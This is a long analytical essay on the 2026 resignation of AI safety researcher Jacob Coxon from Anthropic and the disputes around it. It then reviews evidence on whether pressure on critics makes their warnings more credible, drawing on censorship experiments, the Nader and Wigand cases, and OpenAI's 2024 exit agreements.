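Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks Coxon was already an activist when he joined the industry. He says Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from funds linked to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many give high priority to preventing human extinction. A research group that Goertzel cites says Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme focused on the long-term future. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public.

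Goertzel calls Coxon's fears heartfelt but objects to the popular story of a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and became frightened. In his version, Coxon already expected disaster, took jobs at the leading companies, and chose the best moment to speak out with help from his allies. He adds that Coxon told TIME he hoped to do work like that of Kokotajlo's group, which publishes AI forecasts.

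If Goertzel is right, and Coxon would have resigned with the same message whatever he saw at OpenAI and Anthropic, his resignation would tell outsiders almost nothing about what is happening inside those companies, even if he was sincere. Under the distinction drawn earlier, Goertzel is alleging a knowledge bias rather than a reporting bias.

His evidence, a fellowship and a scholarship, can show which circles someone moved in, but not what they would have concluded if the companies had been more careful. People who worry about a danger may also seek jobs where they can study or reduce it, just as someone who worries about plane crashes might become a safety inspector.

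This theory also fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic staged the resignation to sell shares. If Coxon had been an activist since 2021, he is less likely to have acted as a company publicist. The two theories can be combined, since Goertzel notes that Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation funded the scholarships, was an early investor in Anthropic. But a donor's investment isn't evidence that the company planned the resignation.

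Conservative critics extended the charge from Coxon to the whole field of AI safety. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticises METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for its chief executive's political views. It also compares the field to what it calls the "censorship industry", the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation. Many Republicans already believed that these experts had silenced conservatives, so critics could use that grievance to turn a dispute about a technology company into a partisan issue, as in Frances Haugen's case.

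Critics of the industry allege a campaign on the other side. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 X posts and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected with the White House, AI investors and industry-funded political groups. He also found active critics of AI safety with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismissed the warnings as hype.

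The sudden increase is weak evidence of coordination, because any event with more than 100 million views will prompt many people to comment at once. Johnston also searched for accounts promoting the backlash, so it is unsurprising that he found many politically active ones. His case would be stronger if he had applied the same method to accounts supporting Coxon and found fewer organisational ties. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI.

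Later reporting offers more direct evidence that money shaped some of the debate. In November 2026, Model Republic, the site that ran Johnston's article, published *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which concludes that someone had probably paid more than 80 influencers to promote mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". The campaigns had run for more than a year, so they began well before Coxon resigned. This makes it plausible that some attacks on him were paid for, but the article doesn't identify any.

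### Did a public-relations firm help him?

On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported on X that DEY., a public-relations firm, had been booking Coxon's interviews. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, copied the post to the conservative forum Free Republic. Pirate Wires cited unnamed "familiar sources" and said DEY. represented many prominent advocates of AI safety. It contrasted this with Coxon's earlier insistence that he was not working with any third-party organisations. The post includes no reply from Coxon or the firm.

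One source, whom Pirate Wires described as having direct knowledge, said that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, and that the interviews overlapped with Coxon's going public.

The next day the conservative site RedState published *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). "Receipts" is slang for proof, but Pirate Wires' announcement relied on unnamed sources. Those sources may well be right, and journalists often have good reasons to protect a source, but readers can't check their account as they could a contract or a dated email.

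Even if DEY. booked the interviews, it isn't clear that Coxon lied. He may have had no help before he posted, said so truthfully, and accepted help with interview requests afterward. But if the firm was already arranging his interviews when he said he was working with nobody, the denial was false. To settle this, a reporter would need the exact words of his denial, the date he gave it and the date the firm started work.

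The claim about Soares is relevant to those dates. If it is accurate, someone at the firm probably knew about the resignation in advance, but that would not mean they wrote the posts or persuaded Coxon to leave. The early Wall Street Journal story is also ambiguous. paddo sees it as an ordinary press embargo, in which a journalist gets a story early and agrees not to publish it until a set time. Coxon could have arranged that with a single email.

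Hiring a publicist is almost no evidence for or against a warning, because people with true warnings and people with false ones both want publicity. If Coxon misled the public about the help he had, readers would have reason to doubt claims that depend on his word, such as what executives told him in private, but no new reason to doubt the Hugging Face break-in or Hubinger's account of his own beliefs.

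Pirate Wires argued that the public deserves to know who is behind such an influential warning. That is reasonable, partly because it helps people judge how many independent voices they are hearing. If one firm booked Coxon on one channel and Soares on another in the same week, the timing is no coincidence, but a viewer who sees both may think the two experts raised the alarm separately. Each man may still have reached his opinion by himself.

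### Did it distract from present harms?

Jones believes the coverage of Coxon drew attention away from problems such as copyright theft, biased systems and environmental damage. His article first appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns against AI's harms. He complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI might wipe out humanity and no evidence that it would, and that few interviewers pressed him for either.

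The complaint about evidence is fair, because the thread consists mostly of predictions and reports of other people's fears. Coxon did mention the Hugging Face break-in as a "warning shot", but his seven short posts didn't supply the argument needed to get from a hacking incident to human extinction. He was also willing to sound dramatic, saying in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*.

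Jones also predicts that constant talk of catastrophe will leave the public unsure what to believe and suspicious of every warning. In Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, reading about extinction did not consistently make people take present harms less seriously. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test the effect of years of such headlines, which is closer to what worries Jones.

Jones and Coxon have more in common than Jones's article suggests. Jones criticises AI companies for being unable to explain how their own models work. Coxon asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". People concerned mainly about biased hiring software and people concerned mainly about extinction could both support a rule requiring companies to understand and test a model before releasing it.

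### How politicians responded

Members of Congress reacted more widely to the resignation than to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to Reuters in BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). The response included people who rarely speak forcefully in debates about AI. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them.

| Politician | Party | Response in September or October 2026 |
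|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders | Independent | Agreed with Coxon; promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence |
| Senator Amy Klobuchar | Democrat | Was working with two Republicans on an AI safety bill |
| Senator Ted Cruz | Republican | Called the thread "scary as hell"; was working on the same bill |
| Senate Majority Leader John Thune | Republican | Was working on the same bill |
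| Representative Nathaniel Moran | Republican | Said Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI" |
| Representative Anna Paulina Luna | Republican | Asked for a special session on AI |
| Senator Bernie Moreno | Republican | Accused Amodei of "panic-inducing commentary" |
| President Donald Trump | Republican | Called fears of AI "taking over the World" a hoax |

Republicans appear on both sides, so party alone can't explain the split. However, the table is not a representative sample, because it leaves out most members of Congress and journalists are more likely to report a Republican who supports AI regulation than another Democrat who does.

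Some accounts give Coxon too much credit for the legislation. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the resignation brought Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune together behind one bill, which would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk. But Thune's work on the bill began well before Coxon resigned. When Reuters asked him about it in July, he said it had already taken "quite a while". In September Cruz said he was still working on it. Sanders had also begun drafting his bill to pause AI before the resignation, according to paddo.

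Coxon may still have made a difference by giving politicians an occasion to act, though their actions don't show that he changed their minds. Even Cruz, who had tried to stop states from regulating AI and lost by 99 votes to 1, went on the television programme *The View* to talk about catastrophic risks. A politician may work on a bill for months and need public alarm before promoting it. Sanders also used the moment to invite senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

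Ohio senator Moreno wrote to Amodei on 5 October. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while telling them that its product might lead to their extinction. He cited Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei's remark on CNN as evidence of an "alarmist approach", and wanted Amodei to emphasize national security instead.

Moreno objected to the warnings without showing that they were false. A person could believe Hubinger's estimate and still think Amodei should talk about defences instead of frightening people. Critics on the left could also ask Moreno's question about investors. Jones and Moreno want very different policies, but both think something is wrong when a company sells shares in a technology it describes as potentially deadly.

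Trump's intervention made party loyalty more relevant. Cruz, Moran and Luna had spoken by 10 September, within two days of the resignation. Trump posted later, around the time that the White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Johnston reports. The early Republicans therefore had less guidance from the president about Coxon's warning than those who spoke in October. This fits the idea that party cues take time to develop, but it doesn't show that any of the early Republicans changed position after Trump spoke. Senator Moreno, who was not one of them, was responding mainly to Amodei.

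### Did the public believe Coxon?

View counts, politicians' statements and the number of angry posts can't show how the resignation divided its audience. X has users all over the world, politicians have their own reasons for speaking, and the most active accounts are a poor sample of voters. The autumn polls described earlier covered AI and the people who run AI companies, not Coxon himself.

The most relevant public data in this case concern attention. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found signs that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than it had over the previous year, according to Johnston. Drawing attention could be the effect insiders are best placed to have, since many voters already accepted the danger. But the one-week rise may still have been small if the previous year's change was slight. It also can't be credited to Coxon alone, because Amodei's essay and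 the politicians' reactions followed within days.

A poll could better measure how the audience divided by asking people whether they had heard of the resignation, then asking separately whether they thought Coxon was sincere and whether he was right. Those who had heard of him might already have been more worried than everyone else, so the pollster would also need to know what respondents thought before 8 September. A firm that had surveyed a panel about AI in August could question the same people again and compare their answers.

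## Why can pressure on a critic make the criticism more believable?

Anthropic did not punish Jacob Coxon, so his case can't show how people react when an organisation retaliates against a critic. The best evidence comes from laboratory experiments in the 1970s, from Saudi Arabia and China, and from two American companies that investigated people who had accused them of endangering the public. None of this evidence is about AI. It shows that pressure can make a criticism far better known and sometimes more persuasive, but it doesn't show that pressure usually has these effects.

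### Four ways pressure can backfire

*Exploring the Streisand Effect*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons why trying to hide information can spread it: conflict is interesting, the effort to hide something suggests that it is worth knowing, and censorship offends people. The third reason combines two reactions, wanting the forbidden message and resenting how the messenger was treated, so there are four mechanisms in all.

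Pressure on a critic can draw attention to the criticism, because a fight is news and reaches people who would never have read the original. It can also cause reactance, in which people want a message more because someone has withheld it, and may move towards the view it expresses. People may also ask why a company would punish a false claim, and conclude that the claim is probably true. Finally, the pressure can make people angry if it seems unfair, whether or not they think the critic is right.

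The table shows what each mechanism predicts for different audiences. These are predictions, not findings.

| Mechanism | People who already agree with the critic | People who disagree | Undecided people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Little change, since most know the criticism already | More of them hear it, and some may shift slightly | The largest change, since many hear it for the first time |
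| Reactance | Want to hear the message more | Also want to hear it more, unless they respect whoever is blocking it | Want to hear it more |
| Inference | Slightly more convinced, with little room to rise | No change if they accept the organisation's reasons | Can move furthest in percentage points |
| Anger | Angriest, and readiest to act | Mostly think the critic deserved it, though some object on principle | Sympathise if the treatment looks unfair, without necessarily believing the criticism |

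Pressure on a critic makes the criticism more believable only when people take the pressure as evidence that the criticism is true. Someone who is angry about a firing may demand a law to protect whistleblowers and still think the fired researcher's forecast is absurd.

### How much evidence is a firing?

The odds formula from the discussion of prior beliefs also applies when a company punishes a critic. Suppose Fay thinks there is a 20% chance that an insider's warning is true, which gives odds of 0.25. The company then fires the insider. Fay guesses that 30 of every 100 companies would fire a critic who is right, but only 10 of every 100 would fire one who is wrong, because a company with nothing to hide can answer the criticism instead. For her, the firing is three times as likely if the warning is true, so her odds rise to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about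 43%.

Gus also starts at 20%, but he accepts the company's explanation that it fired the insider for breaking a confidentiality rule. He thinks the company would have fired anyone who did that, whether their warning was true or false. His likelihood ratio is 1, so he stays at 20%.

Many people will be somewhere between Fay and Gus. One might think that 20 companies in each group would fire the critic for breaking rules, and that another 20 in the first group would do it to silence someone who was right. That makes 40 firings against 20, a ratio of 2, which raises the estimate to 33%. A reader who believes that companies mostly fire people with poor judgement might put the ratio at 0.5, which lowers the estimate to 11%.

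The ratio should also depend on what the insider claimed. A company can react differently to true and false claims only if it knows which are true. Executives know whether they skipped a safety test, so punishing an employee who says they did may be evidence that they did. They don't know whether AI will kill everyone by 2030, so their decision to fire someone who predicts it can't depend much on whether the prediction is correct. At most, the firing might suggest that they privately share the fear or dislike hearing about it. Fay's ratio of 3 is therefore easier to defend for a claim about what the company did than for a forecast.

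### What happens when people accept the official reason?

An experiment in China suggests that many people react like Gus, or even turn against the critic. In *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu asked why authoritarian governments so often charge their opponents with ordinary crimes instead of political ones. In 2022 they showed 1,065 people online criticism of the government by an unnamed public figure. One randomly chosen group read nothing about a punishment. The others read that the critic had been sentenced to three years in prison, either for spreading harmful information, for tax evasion or for soliciting prostitutes.

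All three charges reduced support for the critic, and the two unrelated to politics reduced it most. People who read about the tax or prostitution charges supported the arrest more than those who read about the political charge, and were less willing to express solidarity online. They also thought the critic less moral, which Pan and colleagues consider the main reason for the difference.

Respondents mostly believed the charges, and 89% rated the critic's guilt at or above the midpoint of an 11-point scale. People in China may hesitate to doubt a court in a survey, although reminding half the sample that their answers were anonymous made no clear difference. The researchers also cite a 2018 survey in which 85% of the Chinese public called the judicial system trustworthy. American AI companies are trusted far less, and a dismissal isn't a conviction, so a company's stated reason for dismissing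 a critic would probably persuade fewer people.

The experiment measured support for the critic, not whether people thought the criticism was true. Someone could believe that a critic had cheated on their taxes and still think the critic was right about the government. Pan and colleagues expect reactions to split along party lines in polarised countries, because supporters of the party in power would accept a charge that the other side would see as a pretext.

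### Do people want to hear what someone has forbidden?

In 1973 Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold published an experiment that tried to separate reactance from people's feelings about the censor. The experimenter told students who expected to hear a recorded speech that it had been censored, either by a group students liked or by one they disliked. In both cases the students wanted to hear the speech more and moved towards the opinion they expected it to express. If they had only been taking sides against people they disliked, the popular censor should not have had this effect.

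Worchel and Arnold told other students that a group had censored the speech but that the experimenter would play it anyway. These students had lost no freedom, so they had less reason for reactance, and their agreement with the speech now depended on whether they liked the censor. Those who disliked the censor agreed with the speech more than students who knew of no censorship, and those who liked the censor agreed less.

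*The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) tested 194 students at the University of North Carolina. One speech argued that police should never be allowed on campus, which most students opposed, and the other praised mixed dormitories, which most supported. The supposed censor was either the campus YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, a far-right group they disliked. Half the students also heard that the censor had just spent two years studying the subject. Afterwards, a second experimenter collected their opinions in what seemed to be an unrelated survey.

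Censorship made students more eager to hear the speech in seven of the eight combinations, and in those seven they also agreed with it more. On a scale from 1 (agree) to 21 (disagree), students who knew of no censorship averaged 16.4 for the speech against police. Three of the four censored groups averaged between 11 and 12.4, although none of them had heard it. The fourth group, which was told that the YM-YWCA had blocked the speech after a two-year study, became less eager to hear it and averaged 17.5, too close to 16.4 to count as a change. So a censor can avoid backfire if the audience likes the censor, thinks the censor knows the subject, and already disagrees with the speaker.

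Worchel and colleagues concluded that explaining censorship would not help a censor, because the students who reacted differently did not think the YM-YWCA's reason was any better. The Chinese experiment, which seems to contradict this, tested something different. Its respondents read that the speaker was a criminal, while the students heard why a group had blocked a speech, with no suggestion that the speaker had done anything wrong. An accusation against the speaker may protect an organisation from backfire even if a justification for censorship does not.

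The experiments were small, measured students' opinions within the hour, and concerned a speech that nobody could hear. When a company fires an AI researcher, the warning is usually already on the internet and the company can't withdraw it. The students who were going to hear the speech anyway are therefore the better comparison, and they sided with or against the censor depending on whether they liked the censor. Almost half of the people in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll had no trust at all in those who run AI companies. If they behave like those students, many will be drawn to a critic whom an AI company has punished, but more out of distrust than reactance.

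### Jailed critics in Saudi Arabia

The best evidence about real punishments comes from Saudi Arabia, where critics risk prison and torture. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) identified 49 well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned in connection with their online activity between 2010 and 2017. They studied the 36 who still had active Twitter accounts in January 2017, using Google search data and more than 300 million tweets.

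Prison made the people sent there less outspoken. They tweeted less for at least a year after their release than they had before their arrest. Arabic speakers rated the tone of these people's tweets about the regime from −1 (critical) to 1 (supportive). The average rose from −0.7 in the month before arrest to 0.15 in the month after release. Over the following year, the tone turned negative again but stayed less critical than before the arrest.

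Arresting the critics did not deter their followers, who kept replying to and sharing the critics' posts as much as before. The critics' own tweets averaged 13 retweets each in the year before arrest and 60 in the year after release. Their followers' other political tweets became more critical of the regime, its policies and Saudi society, although the increase wasn't consistently statistically significant. Other prominent critics who remained free kept tweeting as much and as critically as before.

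Google searches for the jailed critics jumped immediately after their arrests and soon fell back. This supports the idea that pressure draws attention to critics, but it also suggests that the attention may not last long enough to change many people's opinions.

Pan and Siegel's study may make the followers look braver than they were. To study what followers wrote, they sampled about 30,000 people who had engaged with a critic both before and after the critic's arrest. This left out anyone who was frightened and never mentioned the critic again. The study also left out 13 of the 49 imprisoned people, who had no active account by 2017 and may include those whom prison silenced most thoroughly. Twitter was also growing in these years, which could account for some of the extra retweets.

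Followers might have become more critical because they inferred that the critics were right, or because they were angry at the government for jailing people they admired. The study doesn't establish which, because tweets show what people were willing to write, and people would write much the same thing in either case.

### More access without more sympathy

Government censorship can also fail because people find ways around it, which is separate from the four mechanisms. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. Two political scientists collected posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. In their sample, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% were getting around the block.

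To do so, they needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes their connection through a computer in another country. One VPN app went from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China overnight. A VPN also gives access to every other blocked site, and new Twitter accounts in China rose by more than 600% that day. Most newcomers followed entertainers and athletes at first, but within days they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including some on political subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, also gained readers.

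The researchers called this a "gateway effect", in which people trying to get their photographs back came across political content. Use of Instagram itself fell after the block, so people were not simply drawn to whatever the government had just banned. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that a crisis can have a similar effect, because people following the news closely come across sensitive subjects unrelated to the crisis.

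The Instagram block shows that people will work to keep something they already use every day. It doesn't prove that silencing critics makes them more believable. Most people don't follow AI researchers' warnings every day, so they would have much less reason to get around a block on them.

### How organisations limit outrage

The Streisand effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued a photographer for $50 million in 2003 because a public archive of the California coast included a picture of her house. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) reports that the picture had been downloaded six times before the lawsuit, two of them by her lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, downloads had passed 420,000.

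Jansen and Martin argue that outcomes like this depend on a contest between the organisation, which tries to limit outrage, and its critics, who try to increase it. They list five methods organisations use and a way to counter each.

| Method | Example | How critics can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | In 2009 the trading company Trafigura obtained a court order that stopped newspapers from reporting a question in Parliament, or that the order existed | Reveal the censorship |
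| Discrediting the target | American officials dismissed reporters who investigated CIA plots against Fidel Castro as a lunatic fringe | Show that the critic is credible and has respectable support |
| Reinterpretation | A Scottish council banned a nine-year-old from photographing her school lunches, saying that the pictures made kitchen staff fear for their jobs | Describe the act as an injustice |
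| Official procedures | An organisation refers the dispute to a court or complaints body, which makes the outcome look fair | Appeal to the public instead of waiting for a ruling |
| Intimidation and rewards | McDonald's sued two activists over a leaflet, then offered a settlement that required confidentiality | Refuse, and publicise the offer |

Concealment matters most, because people can't be outraged by something they have never heard of. Trafigura gave up its order by midday, after Twitter users identified the company overnight. The government could officially deny the CIA plots for about 15 years. A Senate committee confirmed one of them in 1975, but Jansen and Martin suggest that by then the public had used up its outrage on Watergate.

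Their list helps readers see what an organisation is doing, but not whether it is in the wrong. A fair investigation and a sham one both count as official procedures. From outside, an employer that truthfully says it fired a critic for misconduct looks the same as one that is trying to discredit a critic. Critics who follow the advice to avoid official channels may also give up the best chance of establishing who is right.

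### General Motors and Ralph Nader

In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a little-known lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused American carmakers of neglecting safety. Its first chapter was about the Corvair, a compact car made by General Motors (GM) that was prone to spin and roll over. According to Pop History Dig, a history website, people in the industry and in government read the book closely, but it sold modestly.

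GM was facing more than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair, and its lawyers wanted to know whether Nader was involved in them. The company hired a detective agency run by Vincent Gillen, a former FBI agent. Gillen told his staff to look into Nader's politics, friends, drinking and sex life. They questioned almost 60 of his friends and relatives, pretending an employer was considering him for a job. Nader also reported late-night phone calls and approaches from two women he didn't know. GM later denied making such calls or using women as lures.

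On 10 February 1966 Nader testified to a Senate subcommittee on car safety. Three days later the *Washington Post* reported that someone was following him. GM admitted on 9 March that it had investigated him but called the matter "routine". The senators didn't accept that, and on 22 March GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader and the subcommittee in front of television cameras. Questioned by the subcommittee's chairman, Abraham Ribicoff, Roche said that a discovery about Nader's sex life would have had nothing to do with whether he was right about the Corvair.

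All three national television networks had Nader on the news that evening, and his book became a bestseller. Congress passed two car safety laws the same year. Time reported in 1966 that Corvair sales had fallen by half from the same period in 1965, partly because of the publicity. Nader sued GM for invasion of privacy, and the company eventually paid him $425,000, according to Time's *Nader v. G.M. (Contd.)*.

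Attention is the clearest mechanism here, since far more people bought the book after the scandal than before it. Anger was also evident, at least among the senators. Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin called GM's conduct "an assault upon freedom in America". But the investigation was poor evidence about the car's safety. Whether or not its product was dangerous, a company facing 100 lawsuits would want to know who was helping the other side. Even Senator Robert Kennedy, who criticised GM's methods, agreed that it had a right to investigate.

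The detectives' failure was better evidence about Nader. They had spent months looking for a scandal or a financial interest in the lawsuits, and Ribicoff told Nader that they "haven't found a damn thing wrong with you". If he had been secretly working for people suing GM, they might well have discovered it, so GM's investigation had removed a reason to doubt his honesty.

The push for new road safety laws began before the public knew about the detectives. Ribicoff's hearings on road safety started in March 1965, and President Lyndon Johnson asked for a highway safety law in January 1966. GM's conduct probably helped the laws pass quickly, but Congress might have passed something similar without it.

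### Brown & Williamson and Jeffrey Wigand

Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American tobacco company, until 1993. In November 1995 he gave sworn evidence for Mississippi, which was suing the industry to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. A court had sealed the evidence, but the *Wall Street Journal* obtained it and published extracts on 26 January 1996. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*, Wigand said that the company's former chairman had lied to Congress when he denied believing nicotine was addictive, and that its lawyers had concealed damaging research. The company's lawyers denied that the chairman had lied.

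The company also attacked Wigand personally. Brenner (1996), in *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, reports that the company's law firm hired John Scanlon, a New York publicist, who called Wigand "a habitual liar" and spread accusations of shoplifting, fraud and spousal abuse. A Kentucky judge temporarily barred Wigand from talking about his time at the company. Brown & Williamson then released a 500-page dossier on supposedly questionable events in his life, according to History on Trial, a Lehigh University website.

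Journalists checked the dossier, and it did the company more harm than good. The *Wall Street Journal* reported "scant evidence" for the accusations, according to a broadcast of CBS's *60 Minutes* transcribed by the campaign website McSpotlight. The Justice Department began to investigate whether the company and Scanlon had intimidated a witness. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls Wigand's sworn evidence the most important to come from inside the industry. An agreement in June 1997 freed him from the industry's lawsuits.

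Before then, Wigand's salary had fallen from $300,000 to the $30,000 he earned as a schoolteacher. He had received death threats, and someone had left a bullet in his family's mailbox, though Brenner doesn't say who was responsible. His wife had told him to leave the house because he had put the family in danger. Someone at another tobacco company who read about this might have admired him and still decided to keep quiet.

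The dossier backfired partly because a large newspaper had the staff to check it. A smaller one might have printed the accusations or dropped the story. Even at CBS, management at first blocked the interview *60 Minutes* had done with Wigand in August 1995, and viewers didn't see the full report until the following February.

Personal attacks were more relevant to Wigand's claims than to Nader's. Nader relied largely on records from lawsuits, which other people could read, so his private life had no bearing on his claims about the Corvair. Some of Wigand's claims, such as what the chairman had really believed, depended on his word, so proof that he had committed fraud would have been a fair reason to doubt them. Many AI insiders are in Wigand's position when they describe what executives say in private.

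Neither case has an opinion poll that measured belief before and after the company acted. Book sales, apologies and headlines show that Nader and Wigand became famous and that their opponents were embarrassed, but not how many people changed their minds about cars or cigarettes because of the detectives or the dossier.

### The critics nobody hears about

The main objection to all this is that successful suppression leaves no visible case, as with the OpenAI staff mentioned earlier who quietly signed exit agreements. Jansen and Martin admit that a collection of backfires has "no control group" and say that the powerful side usually wins.

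Invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose organisations pressure 1,000 critics, 970 give in quietly and 30 cases backfire. If the public hears about all 30 backfires but only 10 of the successes, three-quarters of the known cases are backfires, although the true rate is 3%. Nobody knows the real figures. The forum review includes a guess that backfires large enough for the national news are very rare, and quotes a remark that "most people respond to cease and desist letters by ceasing and desisting".

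This objection applies less to the Saudi study, because Pan and Siegel started with a list of arrests rather than a list of famous backfires. But they could include only arrests that the press had reported, so their data would not include a case in which an official quietly threatened a critic at home.

Partial secrecy is common too. Jansen and Martin compare information to an onion, with a few people at the centre who know everything and many on the outside who know nothing. In 1996 the New Zealand investigator Nicky Hager published a detailed book about Echelon, an electronic spying system run by the United States and four allies. Specialists knew about it from then on, but most of the public did not learn of it until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

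Not everyone wants forbidden information. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) describes a field experiment in China in which free access to the uncensored internet did not by itself lead people to look for politically sensitive news. People started looking for it after the researchers had encouraged them for a while, and they continued after the encouragement ended. If few people are looking for information in the first place, a censor may only need to make it slightly inconvenient to get.

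Organisations may also accept that pressure sometimes backfires if it discourages other critics. A company that fires one researcher and gets a week of bad headlines might still benefit overall if fifty others decide not to speak.

### When is backfire likely?

Pressure is more likely to backfire when the public can see it and the critic is already well known. Pan and Siegel think both conditions mattered in Saudi Arabia. The critic also has to fight back or have allies who will, because people can't be outraged by a lawsuit they never hear about. The audience can be small. The forum review describes a diving company that sued the owners of a scuba forum over claims that its equipment was unsafe. The national press ignored the case, but divers talked about it, and they were the company's customers. For an AI company, the audience that matters might be the few thousand researchers it hopes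 to hire.

For pressure to backfire, onlookers must also feel safe. Pan and Siegel argue that ordinary Saudis kept posting because the arrest of a famous cleric didn't change their own risk. By the same reasoning, members of the public can share a fired AI researcher's posts without risk to themselves, while the researcher's former colleagues have just learned what could happen to them. The firing could therefore make the public more suspicious and the company's staff quieter, which would leave fewer insiders to confirm or correct the warning.

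The organisation's reputation and its stated reason also affect whether pressure backfires. Censorship by the YM-YWCA didn't backfire when students liked the organisation, thought it knew the subject and already disliked the speech. Chinese respondents mostly accepted criminal charges from courts they said they trusted. A company has neither advantage if the audience distrusts it and its explanation seems unrelated to the critic's conduct.

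Finally, people who hear about a criticism are more likely to believe it if they can check it. Readers who heard of Nader because of the detectives could look up the Corvair lawsuits, and lawyers could compare Wigand's account with the tobacco industry's documents. If a fired AI researcher has only a forecast, the firing may bring it millions of new readers without adding any evidence for it.

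## What happened when AI companies put pressure on their critics?

Since 2024 OpenAI has had three public disputes over its treatment of critics. It backed down in the first, which was over its exit agreements, but defended the subpoenas it served on campaign groups in 2025 and its firing of three safety researchers in October 2026.

All the evidence below is about AI, but most of it is letters, posts and news reports. None of the polls described earlier covered these disputes, so they can't show whether the pressure made the public believe the critics more. The effects on company rules and legislation are easier to trace, and there is some evidence about whether AI staff became less willing to speak out.

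### The exit agreements of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly making forecasts. When he announced his resignation in April 2024, he didn't mention the exit agreement he had refused to sign. He confirmed the refusal on 11 May, in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. According to AIWI, the vested shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million.

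The agreement barred signers from criticising OpenAI or doing anything else that might damage its finances or reputation. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he was still bound by the confidentiality promise he had made when he joined. He said he was paying to keep the right to criticise the company later, but wasn't yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". His refusal became news before he had used that right.

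The journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation of the agreements in Vox on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman posted that the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares. He apologised and said he hadn't known the agreements allowed this. Vox later reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known about those terms and approved them.

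OpenAI told former staff in a memo that it had never cancelled any vested shares. If that is true, the company may have obtained more than 500 signatures with a threat it never carried out.

OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard agreement and promised to release former staff from it, unless the company had also agreed not to criticize them. Anthropic had similar terms in its severance agreements. After people began discussing them in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. That date is two weeks after the Vox article, which suggests that the OpenAI dispute influenced Anthropic, though McCandlish's statement doesn't prove it. Neither promise changed the law, so other companies could still use the same terms.

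The "Right to Warn" letter followed on 4 June. Kokotajlo organised it with Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group for free. The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism;
- to create an anonymous way to report concerns;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
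- not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

Companies have the most reason to resist the last of these. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* explains that executives fear staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate", and pointed to an anonymous hotline running since April. Google did not answer journalists' questions, although one current and one former employee of its DeepMind division had signed.

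Of the three disputes, this one has the clearest connection to policy. Five senators wrote to Altman in July 2024 about the agreements and the company's safety commitments. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote separately in August with questions about OpenAI's agreements, and he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, so a connection between the dispute and his bill is plausible. AIWI also credits the case with influencing California's SB 53, but AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and has a reason to stress the link.

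OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer notes that employees' complaints go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

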